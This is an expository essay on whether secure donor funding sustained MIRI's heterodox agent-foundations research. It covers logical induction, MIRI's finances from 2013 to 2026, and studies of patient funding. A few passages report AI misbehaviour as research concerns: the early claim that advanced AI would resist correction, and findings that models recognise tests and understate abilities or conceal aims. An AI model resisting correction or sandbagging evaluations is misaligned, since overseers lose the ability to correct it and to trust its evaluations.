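# Secure institutional funding and the survival of heterodox alignment agendas

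## Unusual alignment research and who pays for it

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. This is hard because a system optimises the objective its designers wrote down, which can differ from the one they intended. For example, a program learning a game in a simulator may find that exploiting a bug scores better than playing well. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) frames the problem as how to build agents that behave as their users intend. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) considered a more demanding case, a machine smarter than any person, and called it "aligned" only if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They argued that such a machine would by default have reasons to gather resources and resist correction, since doing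 so makes almost any goal easier to reach.

Much alignment research now happens inside the companies that build large AI models, but a few small institutes, funded mostly by donations, have spent years pursuing approaches that the rest of the field thought unpromising. The best known is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. It turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 its main programme was agent foundations, a branch of mathematical research, but it has since changed its focus.

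### What makes an agenda heterodox

A heterodox agenda is a research programme that most researchers and funders in the field at the time consider unpromising or irrelevant. The label depends on the field's opinion at a given date, not on the content of the research, and it leaves open whether the research will turn out to be useful.

In 2016, MIRI's small staff pursued a heterodox agenda and a fairly conventional one at the same time. The heterodox agenda was the mathematical programme MIRI had posted in December 2014. MIRI named it "Agent Foundations" in 2016, partly to distinguish it from the newer agenda, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) set out the newer agenda, which concerned machine learning, and noted that many of its eight research areas already interested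 the wider machine-learning community.

Whether an agenda counts as unusual also depends on the date. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein wrote that comparatively little effort went into aligning superintelligent systems. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) had listed the loss of human control over AI among the problems to study. It drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The worry that once set MIRI apart is now common, though its mathematics is still unusual.

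### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is mathematical research on what ideal reasoning and agency are, meant to provide a basis for designing safe AI. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to pursue goals.

Soares and Fallenstein based their case for this theoretical work on the limits of testing. They cited a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, meant to produce an oscillator, instead used the tracks of a circuit board as a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A powerful search process can find solutions its designers didn't anticipate, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. If the system is smarter than people, unexpected behaviour could be catastrophic. Designers therefore need to know why the system should work, which requires an exact statement of the problem it is supposed to solve and an explanation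 of why this particular system solves it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but they thought work on the problem statement could start at once.

Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe carefully argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves and works backwards. No computer could search the whole tree, but engineers could use the description to understand what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for intelligence in general. Their open problems included how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should weigh actions it will never take, and how it could trust a successor smarter than itself.

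Another item on the list was logical uncertainty, and it led to MIRI's best-known result. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Someone who has not done the calculation should presumably give it a probability of about 10%. Standard probability theory forbids this. One of its laws states that

if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).

If the digit is 7, the claim that it is 7 is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfectly consistent reasoner must then be at least as sure of that claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is something else, by the same argument the claim must have probability zero. The theory therefore allows uncertainty about coin tosses but not about arithmetic.

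In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a partial solution that treats beliefs as prices. Each mathematical statement has an imaginary share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement on day *n* is the price at which it will buy or sell the share that day. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of established statements. Traders are computer programs that look at the day's prices and place orders. The time needed to compute a trader's strategy for day *n* must grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

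A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no trader can exploit. A trader exploits the prices if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A value or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of true and false that the theorem prover has not yet ruled out.

That one condition does a surprising amount of work:

- **Remote digits of pi.** Consider a sequence of digits so far out that no fast program can predict them, and suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 5 cents. A trader that knows nothing about pi can keep buying. If the digits behave as though random, one share in ten pays a dollar, so the average profit is 5 cents a share. By limiting how many unsettled shares it holds at a time, the trader keeps its risk bounded while its winnings pile up forever. The definition rules this out, so the price must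 approach 10 cents.
- **Consistency.** If a statement and its negation each cost 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be certain of a dollar. It need not understand what the statement is about.
- **Settling down.** If a price swung between 30 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Prices must therefore converge.

The paper's main theorem is that a computable reasoner can meet the condition. Traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change, so for every trader there are prices at which it would not trade. The algorithm merges the traders into one "supertrader", adding more each day, and posts prices at which the supertrader has nothing to gain.

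Garrabrant and colleagues also collected 17 properties that they or earlier writers had wanted in a good reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed the algorithm to satisfy only two, that it be computable and that it be hard to exploit, and proved that ten more followed. They took this as a sign that they had captured part of what good reasoning is. They were also open about the algorithm's limitations, calling it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is extremely slow, it cannot focus its computation on a question that matters, and its guarantees concern the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is. The theorems don't determine what probabilities it would assign to the possible values of the 87,653rd digit on any particular day.

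This work bears on AI safety because an AI system that predicts the effects of its plans, of running a piece of software, or of changing its own code is estimating the results of computations it has no time to carry out. Formal logic works badly for a reasoner that reasons about itself, and probability theory treats the computations as already done. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that engineers would one day relate practical shortcuts to an ideal that provably behaves well. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s was a precedent. No computer can run it, but its basic recipe of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper* (2016), added a more concrete hope, which concerned AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. Such a system should not conclude from a blunder at chess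 that the player wanted to lose, so it needs a model of people who cannot think through everything their moves imply.

The theorems are correct, but it is doubtful that they will lead to safer machines. That step relies on an analogy with Solomonoff induction and on the hope that somebody will find usable approximations. Other theorists could find the mathematics interesting without believing that it would help align an AI, and Aaronson didn't need to believe it either to point readers of his computer-science blog to the work in *Stuff That's Happened*. An early commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a LessWrong discussion, doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before advanced AI, and thought safety and capability would have to develop together.

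### The mainstream in 2026

Mainstream alignment research took roughly that commenter's route. It starts from neural networks that companies have already trained, which are programs that learn their behaviour from large amounts of data instead of following rules someone wrote. Researchers adjust the network after its main training, test it for dangerous abilities, look inside it for signs of deception, and monitor it in use. The priorities that Casper and Mindermann single out as critical fit this pattern, and none of them is a theory of ideal reasoning. They are preventing misuse, securing models whose parameters anyone can download, and finding tests and controls that still work on systems able to undermine them.

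Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that more than 500 people were working on nudging models towards better behaviour, mostly in AI companies' own training teams, while three were working on the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical programme close in spirit to agent foundations. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, so the figures are rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

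Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 that passing tests is not enough, and that part of their argument has held up. Casper and Mindermann report that models can now sometimes recognise a test, and may then understate what they can do or conceal bad aims. This supports Soares and Fallenstein's diagnosis much more than their remedy, because mainstream researchers have responded by trying to build better tests and monitors, and a logical inductor offers them little help with either.

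### Why donors paid

Universities and companies rarely funded agent foundations as a programme for safe AI. Their reasons must mostly be inferred, and the best evidence is how Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems. They wanted "uncrowded" topics, which few people were already working on and ordinary AI research might never solve. They considered program verification crucial but left it out because it already had an active community. They also wanted tools specifically for building aligned systems, rather than intelligent systems in general.

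Both criteria put off the usual funders. An academic who wants a post or a grant needs colleagues who can judge the work, and an uncrowded topic has few. Universities did support much of the research that these agendas build on. *Logical Induction*, for example, draws on decades of work by logicians, philosophers and computer scientists. But universities seldom supported attempts to combine that research into foundations for machines that did not exist and might be decades away. A company gains little from a tool that does not make its product more capable and that its inventors call impractical. It has more reason to fund mainstream safety work. Casper and Mindermann observe that worries about reliability and security are holding back the adoption of AI agents, so a company that resolves them can sell more.

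If the danger is real and hardly anyone is working on a possible answer, a donor who cares mainly about preventing a catastrophe has a reason to fund that work, since the money won't duplicate anyone else's. The donor doesn't need a product or a journal article, and can accept a small chance of success if enough is at stake. MIRI depended on donors who thought this way. It announced *Logical Induction* and its yearly public fundraiser in the same newsletter, in October 2016.

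The pattern has since weakened. Arb Research lists both philanthropic and government funders for the learning-theoretic agenda. The philanthropic funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme financed largely by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The government funders include two British bodies, the research agency ARIA and the AI Security Institute. Unusual theory can now attract some public money, though the agenda's total funding supports about three people.

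### Two questions about secure money

Some donated money is secure, meaning it will continue for several years whether or not outsiders approve of the interim results. Such funding raises two questions about a heterodox agenda. Did it keep researchers working on the agenda when they would otherwise have stopped? And did it shield the work from correction by cutting them off from outside information about whether the agenda would succeed?

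People easily run the two together. Someone who thinks agent foundations was hopeless may see its long life as proof that MIRI had stopped listening, while an admirer may see the same years as proof that patient funding works. Neither inference is sound, because every combination of answers is possible:

| | Researchers stayed open to correction | Researchers were cut off from correction |
|---|---|---|
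| **Security sustained the work** | They pursue an unpopular idea for years and revise it when good objections arrive | They pursue it for years and miss the evidence that it is failing |
| **Security did not sustain the work** | They have money to go on, but a good objection persuades them to stop | They have money to go on, but stop for reasons that no outsider has checked |

The table does not show whether the agenda was right. Researchers in the top left may be listening carefully and still be wrong, if nobody has thought of the decisive objection. Those in the bottom right may have dropped an idea that would have worked.

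## What makes funding secure, and how secure MIRI was

MIRI's funding was insecure for much of its history, contrary to the premise of both questions. In the early years of agent foundations, MIRI could rarely predict its funding more than eighteen months ahead. Its largest reserves came in 2021, after it had begun to scale back its alignment research.

### Five kinds of security

People call funding secure when the funder has committed for years, or when the recipient has large reserves, can spend the money freely, has many independent donors, or employs researchers who cannot easily lose their jobs. An organisation can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

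A commitment lasts until the funder's next decision, and an expected grant is not a commitment. In late 2019 MIRI's estimate of its reserves included $600,000 it expected from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on catastrophic risks. MIRI (2020) reported that it received $300,000. A formal promise was more reliable. Open Philanthropy had awarded MIRI $7.7 million, of which Ben Delo, co-founder of a cryptocurrency trading platform, was to supply $1.46 million. Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with Delo, but it had promised the full sum, and MIRI received it after other funders covered his share.

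Runway is reserves divided by yearly spending, so it depends on which year's spending one uses. Forethought, a small research institute, had enough money in 2025 to last until mid-December 2026 on its baseline budget. It needed another $2.4 million to reach June 2027 on that budget, or $3.9 million if it expanded, according to Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). An organisation that hires as fast as it raises money can grow richer without becoming more secure, as MIRI did. Its reserves rose from $3.1 million at the end of 2016 to $8.6 million at the end of 2019, but its runway, based on the following year's spending, fell from about 18 months to about 13.

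General support, which the recipient may spend on any of its work, makes an organisation more financially secure but does little to protect a particular agenda, because managers can move the money elsewhere. Earmarked money has the opposite effect. According to MIRI's *2014 Review* (2015), MIRI planned to keep contributing to AI Impacts, a forecasting project outside its main research, only until the earmarked funds ran out. A donor who wanted work on agent foundations to continue even if MIRI changed its mind would have had to earmark a gift for it. MIRI reported no such condition on any of its largest gifts.

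Counting donors is a poor way to measure independence, because two donors may draw on one fortune. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists SFF and Jaan Tallinn separately, at $3.4 million and $1.6 million, though Tallinn largely finances SFF. Separate fortunes can also rise and fall together. FAR.AI, which does AI safety research, secured over $30 million in 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). These three funders draw on the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Tallinn respectively, who all invested in Anthropic in 2021. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of safety money depends on two stock-market listings. A fall in the price of AI shares could shrink all three funders' budgets in the same year.

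The hardest case is a rich institute that can dismiss its staff at any time. Employers in California, where MIRI is based, can usually dismiss people without giving a reason. MIRI took in more than $6 million in 2020 and held no winter fundraiser, partly because it had already raised so much. MIRI (2020) also announced that some researchers were leaving because the institute was moving away from the work that suited them. Whether they resigned or were dismissed, MIRI's reserves didn't keep them there. Researchers at such an institute can rely on its reserves only as long as its leaders want their work.

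### What MIRI thought would be enough

In 2016 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, told Open Philanthropy that he would spend no additional time on fundraising if MIRI had a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves. That budget would have paid for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. He would have spent any further money on prizes for solving open problems in AI safety.

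Two years of such a budget comes to $6–8 million. MIRI had $2.4–2.6 million and a budget of about $2 million a year, according to Open Philanthropy. Its runway was therefore about

$2.5 million ÷ $2 million a year = 1.25 years, or 15 months.

MIRI (2016) put its runway at 14 months because it used the slightly larger budget it planned for 2017. Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it stop prioritizing fundraising. But Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research and settled on $500,000 for one year.

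### The accounts from 2013 to 2025

The figures below come from the tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, except those for 2025, which MIRI (2025) forecast before its December fundraiser. Reserves are net assets, or everything MIRI owned less everything it owed. By this measure MIRI had $15.2 million at the end of 2024, close to the $16 million in reserves it had projected. The first runway column divides reserves by that year's spending. The second divides them by the following year's spending, which is closer to what the reserves had to cover. The last runway figure uses the $8 million MIRI expected to spend in 2026.

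| Year | Income ($m) | Spending ($m) | Reserves at year's end ($m) | Runway at that year's spending (years) | Runway at next year's spending (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 2014 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 2015 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2016 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 2017 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 2018 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
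| 2019 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2021 | 25.6 | 6.8 | 29.6 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 2022 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 23.8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 19.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 15.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2025 (forecast) | – | 7.1 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

In the first years, MIRI had to raise nearly all of its income anew each year. About a third of what it raised in 2013 came from one cryptocurrency developer, Jed McCaleb, who gave $525,000 in the currency XRP. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists $0 in grants. In 2014, two matching campaigns and a one-day online drive brought in about $775,000 of the $1.24 million MIRI raised.

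MIRI's finances were less stable in this period than they look in the table. In November 2016 it had just missed its fundraising target by $160,000. Its income for the year was $1.73 million, which would not cover the year's spending even with Open Philanthropy's grant. According to MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), it also had more candidates for three-month research trials than it could pay for. Donors closed the gap in December, and MIRI finished the year with a surplus of about $600,000, but it could not have counted on that when deciding whom to hire in November.

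### Open Philanthropy's grants and MIRI's growth

Open Philanthropy made four main grants to MIRI, worth $14.6 million in all.

| Awarded | Amount | Period | Terms and aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Strong chance of renewal, with a deeper reassessment likely after two years |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | General support, meant to bring Open Philanthropy's share to about half of MIRI's budget |
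| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | General support on top of the 2017 grant; the amount includes money added in November 2019 |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | General support; with the rest of the 2019 grant, about 60% of MIRI's expected budgets |

MIRI's first large multi-year grant came from Open Philanthropy in 2017. Open Philanthropy made the grant sooner than planned, largely because of a very positive review of *Logical Induction*. The grant also arrived during a cryptocurrency boom. MIRI (2018) reported raising $5.85 million in 2017, about 42% of it in cryptocurrency. The December fundraiser alone raised $2.5 million, twice its highest target, according to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018).

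MIRI's funding would now last longer than its reserves alone, because Open Philanthropy still owed it two instalments of $1.25 million. Together with the $7.6 million in reserves, that made $10.1 million. MIRI planned to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019, so it could have lasted about three years without another donor. It actually spent $3.7 million and $6.1 million, which would have used up nearly all of the $10.1 million in two years.

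By 2017 MIRI had chosen to drop its plan to level off its spending at $3–4 million a year, because it now wanted to hire software engineers as well as mathematicians (MIRI 2017). In 2018 its spending reached that range, and it ended the year with more than two years' reserves at that rate, which met the standard Soares had set in 2016. But it planned a bigger budget for 2019, and against that budget it put its reserves at about 1.5 years. It asked donors for up to $1.2 million more (MIRI 2018).

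Larger budgets also meant that MIRI had more to lose when big donors stayed away. Its 2019 fundraiser brought in $601,120 of the $1 million it wanted. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (MIRI, 2020) explained that one to four large donors usually decide how a fundraiser turns out, and this time nobody gave more than $100,000. Some donors were waiting for the price of ether, a cryptocurrency, to recover. Others felt unable to judge research that MIRI was keeping private. The damage was modest, since MIRI had wanted reserves of 1.25–1.5 years (MIRI, 2019) and ended up with 1.2–1.4.

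The 2020 grant did as much for MIRI's security as its reserves did. Together with the rest of the 2019 grant, it brought in $4.38 million a year for two years, or about $8.8 million. With the $8.6 million in reserves, that made $17.4 million. MIRI spent $14.5 million in 2020 and 2021, so this money would have lasted into the middle of 2022 with no other income. MIRI's weakness was that it depended on a single funder, which could decline to renew. Most of the 2020 grant, $6.24 million according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020), came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

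### The gifts of 2021

In 2021 an anonymous investor gave MIRI cryptocurrency that it sold for $15.6 million. The donor allowed MIRI to spend up to $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025 onward. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, then unexpectedly gave MIRI ether worth $4.4 million, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*. These two gifts made up more than three quarters of MIRI's 2021 income.

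The cap limited how fast MIRI could spend the large gift, but not what it could spend it on. It didn't keep MIRI from covering its expenses. At the end of 2021, $13.1 million of the gift was still locked, which left $16.5 million of MIRI's reserves free. MIRI spent $18.7 million over the next three years. The gift could supply $7.5 million of that, so even with no new income MIRI would have needed only $11.2 million from the free reserves. The cap did stop MIRI from spending the whole gift on another burst of hiring, which was probably a useful protection, since growth had used up its security once before.

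From 2022 to 2024 MIRI took in $5.3 million, less than a third of what it spent, and ran no fundraisers. It could still have paid its staff if its donors had stopped giving entirely.

MIRI therefore had funding for years before that funding was secure. In the first years of agent foundations, from 2013 to 2016, it had hardly any money promised for more than a year, apart from a small three-year grant from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk. It had enough money in sight for two or three years at the end of 2017 and again in early 2020. By the end of 2021 it had enough for more than four years, but by its own account it had begun cutting back its alignment research in late 2020. Secure funding cannot explain how agent foundations survived before 2017, because MIRI was short of money in those years.

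### What the money of 2026 pays for

By late 2024 MIRI was turning to public communication and policy, and it did not know whether donors who had funded its alignment research would fund this work too. It could wait to find out because it expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. Much of its reserves were invested in the stock market, and a good year there had helped.

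A year later it expected to have $10 million, enough for 15 months on its median budget of $8 million for 2026, or for a year if spending reached $10 million. It wanted two years' worth, so in December 2025 it set out to raise the missing $6 million in its first fundraiser for six years. It raised $3.4 million: $1.8 million from about 350 donors, and $1.6 million from SFF, which had agreed to match what others gave up to that amount. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor added $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million, as MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported. Before any of the year's spending, that makes

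$10m + $3.4m + $2.9m + $10m = $26.3 million,

or about 3.3 years of the $8 million budget. MIRI describes this as roughly tripling its reserves. It is still not a broad base of support, because Moskovitz's gift comes from the same fortune as most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

Very little of this money supports agent foundations. For 2026, MIRI budgeted $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. The research figure includes most of its governance work. In autumn 2026 MIRI published a memo on China's statements about AI governance and ran AI StopWatch, a news and analysis channel. In 2025 it had said it would continue supporting "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research", but the announcement of the new gifts doesn't reserve any of the money for it.

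## The argument that security frees researchers to try unusual ideas

Supporters of secure funding argue that it gives researchers time to fail. Their argument has four steps:

1. Unusual work fails early more often than conventional work does.
2. Funders who look at early results when they decide on renewal therefore drop it.
3. A funder who tolerates early failure keeps it alive.
4. Some of the surviving work pays off, by enough to cover the cost of the rest.

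*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) illustrates the argument with the case of Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah. In 1980 he asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. One was a method for changing a chosen gene in mammalian cells, which the reviewers thought had almost no chance of working. NIH gave him the grant but urged him to drop that project. He put almost all his effort into it instead, knowing that his funding would end if he had no good data in time. Within four years he had the data, and NIH renewed the grant. In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for work that grew out of it.

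People tell this story because the gamble worked. They rarely hear from scientists who ignored similar advice and lost their laboratories, so the argument needs evidence from many researchers, including those who failed.

There is good evidence that unusual work gains recognition slowly. In *Funding model and creativity in science*, Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018) summarise earlier research which found that papers combining sources in new ways are more likely than others to become highly cited, but that their citations vary more and come later. A funder who assesses such work after three years may therefore see no sign of its influence.

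There is also evidence that funders penalise risky research. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) studied more than 100,000 grants from 1980 to 2015 and found that the NIH renewed riskier ones at markedly lower rates. The penalty was larger for new investigators, and it appeared on all four of the paper's measures of risk: extreme results, disruption of earlier research, departure from the researcher's own past work, and distance from what others in the field were doing.

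Part of the penalty may be deserved, since some risky projects fail because the idea is bad. The study also didn't cover what happens before a researcher has a grant. In a proposal for Brookings (2023), Azoulay listed first applications as a subject still to be studied. They might carry a penalty too, in part because agencies usually average their reviewers' scores. *Choose Your Moments*, a study of biomedical researchers, points out that novel ideas are less likely to get high ratings from everyone. A proposal that half the panel loves and half dislikes can therefore lose to one that every reviewer finds acceptable.

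### Manso's model of innovation

The economist Gustavo Manso worked out how an employer could get someone to take such risks. In the model of Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, a worker has two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. In each period the worker can use a conventional method, try a new one, or idle. Everyone knows the conventional method's chance of success, p₁. Nobody knows the new method's chance, p₂. The new method looks worse at first, but one success would make it look better than the conventional one:

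E[p₂] < p₁ < E[p₂ | success]

Here E means the expected value, given what the worker knows so far.

Suppose that the conventional method works half the time, and that the new one either always works or never does. The chance that it works is 40%. The worker can then expect the following number of successes over the two periods:

| Plan | Expected successes |
|---|---|
| Use the conventional method twice | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
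| Try the new method, and go back to the conventional one if it fails | 0.4 + (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 1.1 |
| Use the new method twice, whatever happens | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |

Manso uses "exploration" to mean trying the new method and going back to the old one if it fails. The new method is worth trying only because the worker can give it up, and repeating it even after it fails is the worst of the three plans.

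The employer sees results but not methods. If it pays for every success, the worker has a reason to choose the conventional method, which is more likely to succeed in the first period. The cheapest contract that produces exploration therefore pays nothing for success in the first period but pays for success in the second, including success after an early failure. For very risky projects it may even pay for early failure, because a failure can be better evidence than two successes that the worker tried something new. A worker who fails twice would then earn more than one who succeeds and then fails.

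This works only if the employer commits in advance. Under a series of short contracts, it would have to reward the first period's result straight away. Rewarding success would push the worker towards the conventional method, and rewarding failure would encourage idleness. If the new method takes enough extra effort, no series of short contracts will get the worker to try it.

Manso makes a more qualified case for job security. The threat of dismissal after a failure discourages workers from idling, but also from trying a new method. If the new method takes much more effort than the conventional one, the employer should commit to keeping the worker after a failure, even when dismissal would by then be cheaper. If it takes little extra effort, the main risk is idleness, and the threat of dismissal helps.

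That qualification matters for heterodox institutes. Someone who joins a small institute to work on its unpopular agenda probably needs little encouragement to pursue it. The incentive argument for job security is therefore weaker there than in an ordinary university department, where a researcher could switch to safer topics. The institute's staff may still need secure funding to cover basic living expenses such as rent.

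Manso also considers an employer who can see whether the first attempt failed when the worker cannot. To get the worker to explore, the employer must then share the result. A worker who never hears about the failure doesn't know to go back to the conventional method, and in the example above would average 0.8 successes instead of 1.1, which is worse than never having tried the new method. The model thus supports protecting people from the consequences of early failure while still telling them when they have failed.

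### How long to wait

Because the model has only two periods, it doesn't show how many failures a funder should tolerate. Suppose one research agenda in four is good. A good agenda has a 50% chance each year of producing a success the funder can see, and a worthless one never produces any. The funder tries every agenda for a fixed number of years and keeps those that succeed.

A one-year trial keeps half of the good agendas. A three-year trial keeps 87.5% of them, because a good agenda has a 0.5³, or 12.5%, chance of failing three times in a row. But the funder also pays for three years of every worthless agenda.

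Meanwhile, each failure is evidence against the agenda. After one year without a success, the chance that it is good falls from 25% to

(0.25 × 0.5) ÷ (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75) = 14%.

After three such years it is 4%. The last column of the table shows the cost of waiting, measured in the years of funding the funder spends, across all the agendas still on trial, for each good one it discovers that year.

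| Year of trial | Good agendas discovered so far | Chance that an agenda with no success yet is good | Years of funding per good agenda discovered this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 14% | 8 |
| 2 | 75% | 8% | 14 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 4% | 26 |
| 4 | 94% | 2% | 50 |
| 5 | 97% | 1% | 98 |

Funders therefore need a rule for when to stop waiting. A funder who thinks a good agenda is worth 30 years of funding should stop after the third year. Higher stakes justify only a somewhat longer wait, because the funding needed for another discovery nearly doubles each year. A donor who values a good agenda at 1,000 years of funding should still stop after the eighth. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024), a review of research on grant competitions, likewise recommends that funding systems make it easy to abandon fruitless ideas quickly.

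These numbers depend a lot on how quickly a good agenda shows results. If a good agenda has a 10% chance of a visible success each year instead of 50%, then an agenda that has had none still has a 20% chance of being good after three years, and a 10% chance after ten. Mathematical work on the foundations of agency may well be this slow. A funder should therefore estimate the pace before the trial begins, since any group without results can say afterwards that its field is slow.

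The example also assumes that everyone can recognise a success. *Logical Induction* was plainly a success as mathematics, but that doesn't settle whether it was a success for alignment. Real reviewers also misjudge both good and bad work, so a single bad review is weaker evidence than a failure in the example.

### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grant holders

The best-known test of the argument compares two ways of paying for biomedical research in the United States. Most academic life scientists depend on NIH, whose standard grant for a project that a researcher proposes is called an R01. A few hold appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit that pays them to run laboratories at their own universities. Azoulay and colleagues chose the comparison because HHMI's rules resemble Manso's recommendations:

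| | NIH R01 grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Usual length | Three to five years | Five years, typically renewed at least once |
| What the money is for | A particular project with set goals | A person, who may change projects |
| First review | As strict as any other | Lenient |
| If the funder does not renew | The money ends | Two more years of money while the laboratory looks for other support |
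| Feedback | Written criticism of uneven depth | An oral defence before eminent outside scientists, and yearly meetings with other investigators |

They checked that HHMI followed its rules in practice. About 16% of investigators lost their appointments at the first review, and publication records had no detectable effect on who did. At the second review, 28% of those remaining lost theirs, and publications mattered a good deal. Although HHMI is patient, at those rates about four in ten investigators lose their appointments within two reviews.

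Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields but still relied largely on NIH. The groups differed from the start, since HHMI picks people who have already made an important discovery. The researchers therefore dropped 49 scientists who had no close match in the other group, gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI investigators, and compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

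By this method, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%. It raised the number of papers among the most cited 5% in the life sciences by 55%, and among the most cited 1% by 97%. The investigators also failed more often, publishing about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. Their papers' subjects were newer and overlapped about 10% less with their earlier work.

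The timing also supports the argument. The two groups did equally well for about three years after the appointments, and the HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder who compared them at the end of a three-year grant would have seen no benefit.

Much of the raw difference arises because HHMI picks better scientists. Without adjustments for earlier careers, HHMI investigators appear to write 162% more papers in the top 1%, rather than 97% more. But picking better scientists doesn't obviously explain why HHMI investigators also produce more flops, which suggests that the appointments did change what people attempted. The adjustments only cover what the researchers could measure, however, and Azoulay and colleagues say they cannot rule out that HHMI's judges are good at spotting people who are about to branch out anyway.

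Even if the appointments caused the whole difference, security may not explain all of it. HHMI investigators also had more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH-funded researchers. They may have attracted better students too. Most importantly, they received unusually good criticism. The study tests patient funding combined with generous budgets and expert feedback, so a donor cannot learn from it what patience alone would achieve.

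### What professors do after tenure

Tenure comes closer to isolating the effect of security. US universities either dismiss professors after several years of probation or give them jobs for life. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 professors in 15 disciplines, all tenured between 2012 and 2015, from five years before tenure to five years after.

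Publication rates climbed steeply before tenure and peaked around the year before it. Afterward, output stayed high in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. Very few people stopped publishing altogether. Output may hold up better in the laboratory sciences because professors there must keep winning grants to pay for their teams of students and junior researchers, so tenure removes less of the pressure to publish.

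Tripodi and colleagues counted a paper as novel if it cited a rare combination of journals. The share of novel papers rose over the eleven years, while the share of papers among the most cited 5% in their subfield fell. About two thirds of professors took up at least one new topic after tenure, and about a third dropped an old one.

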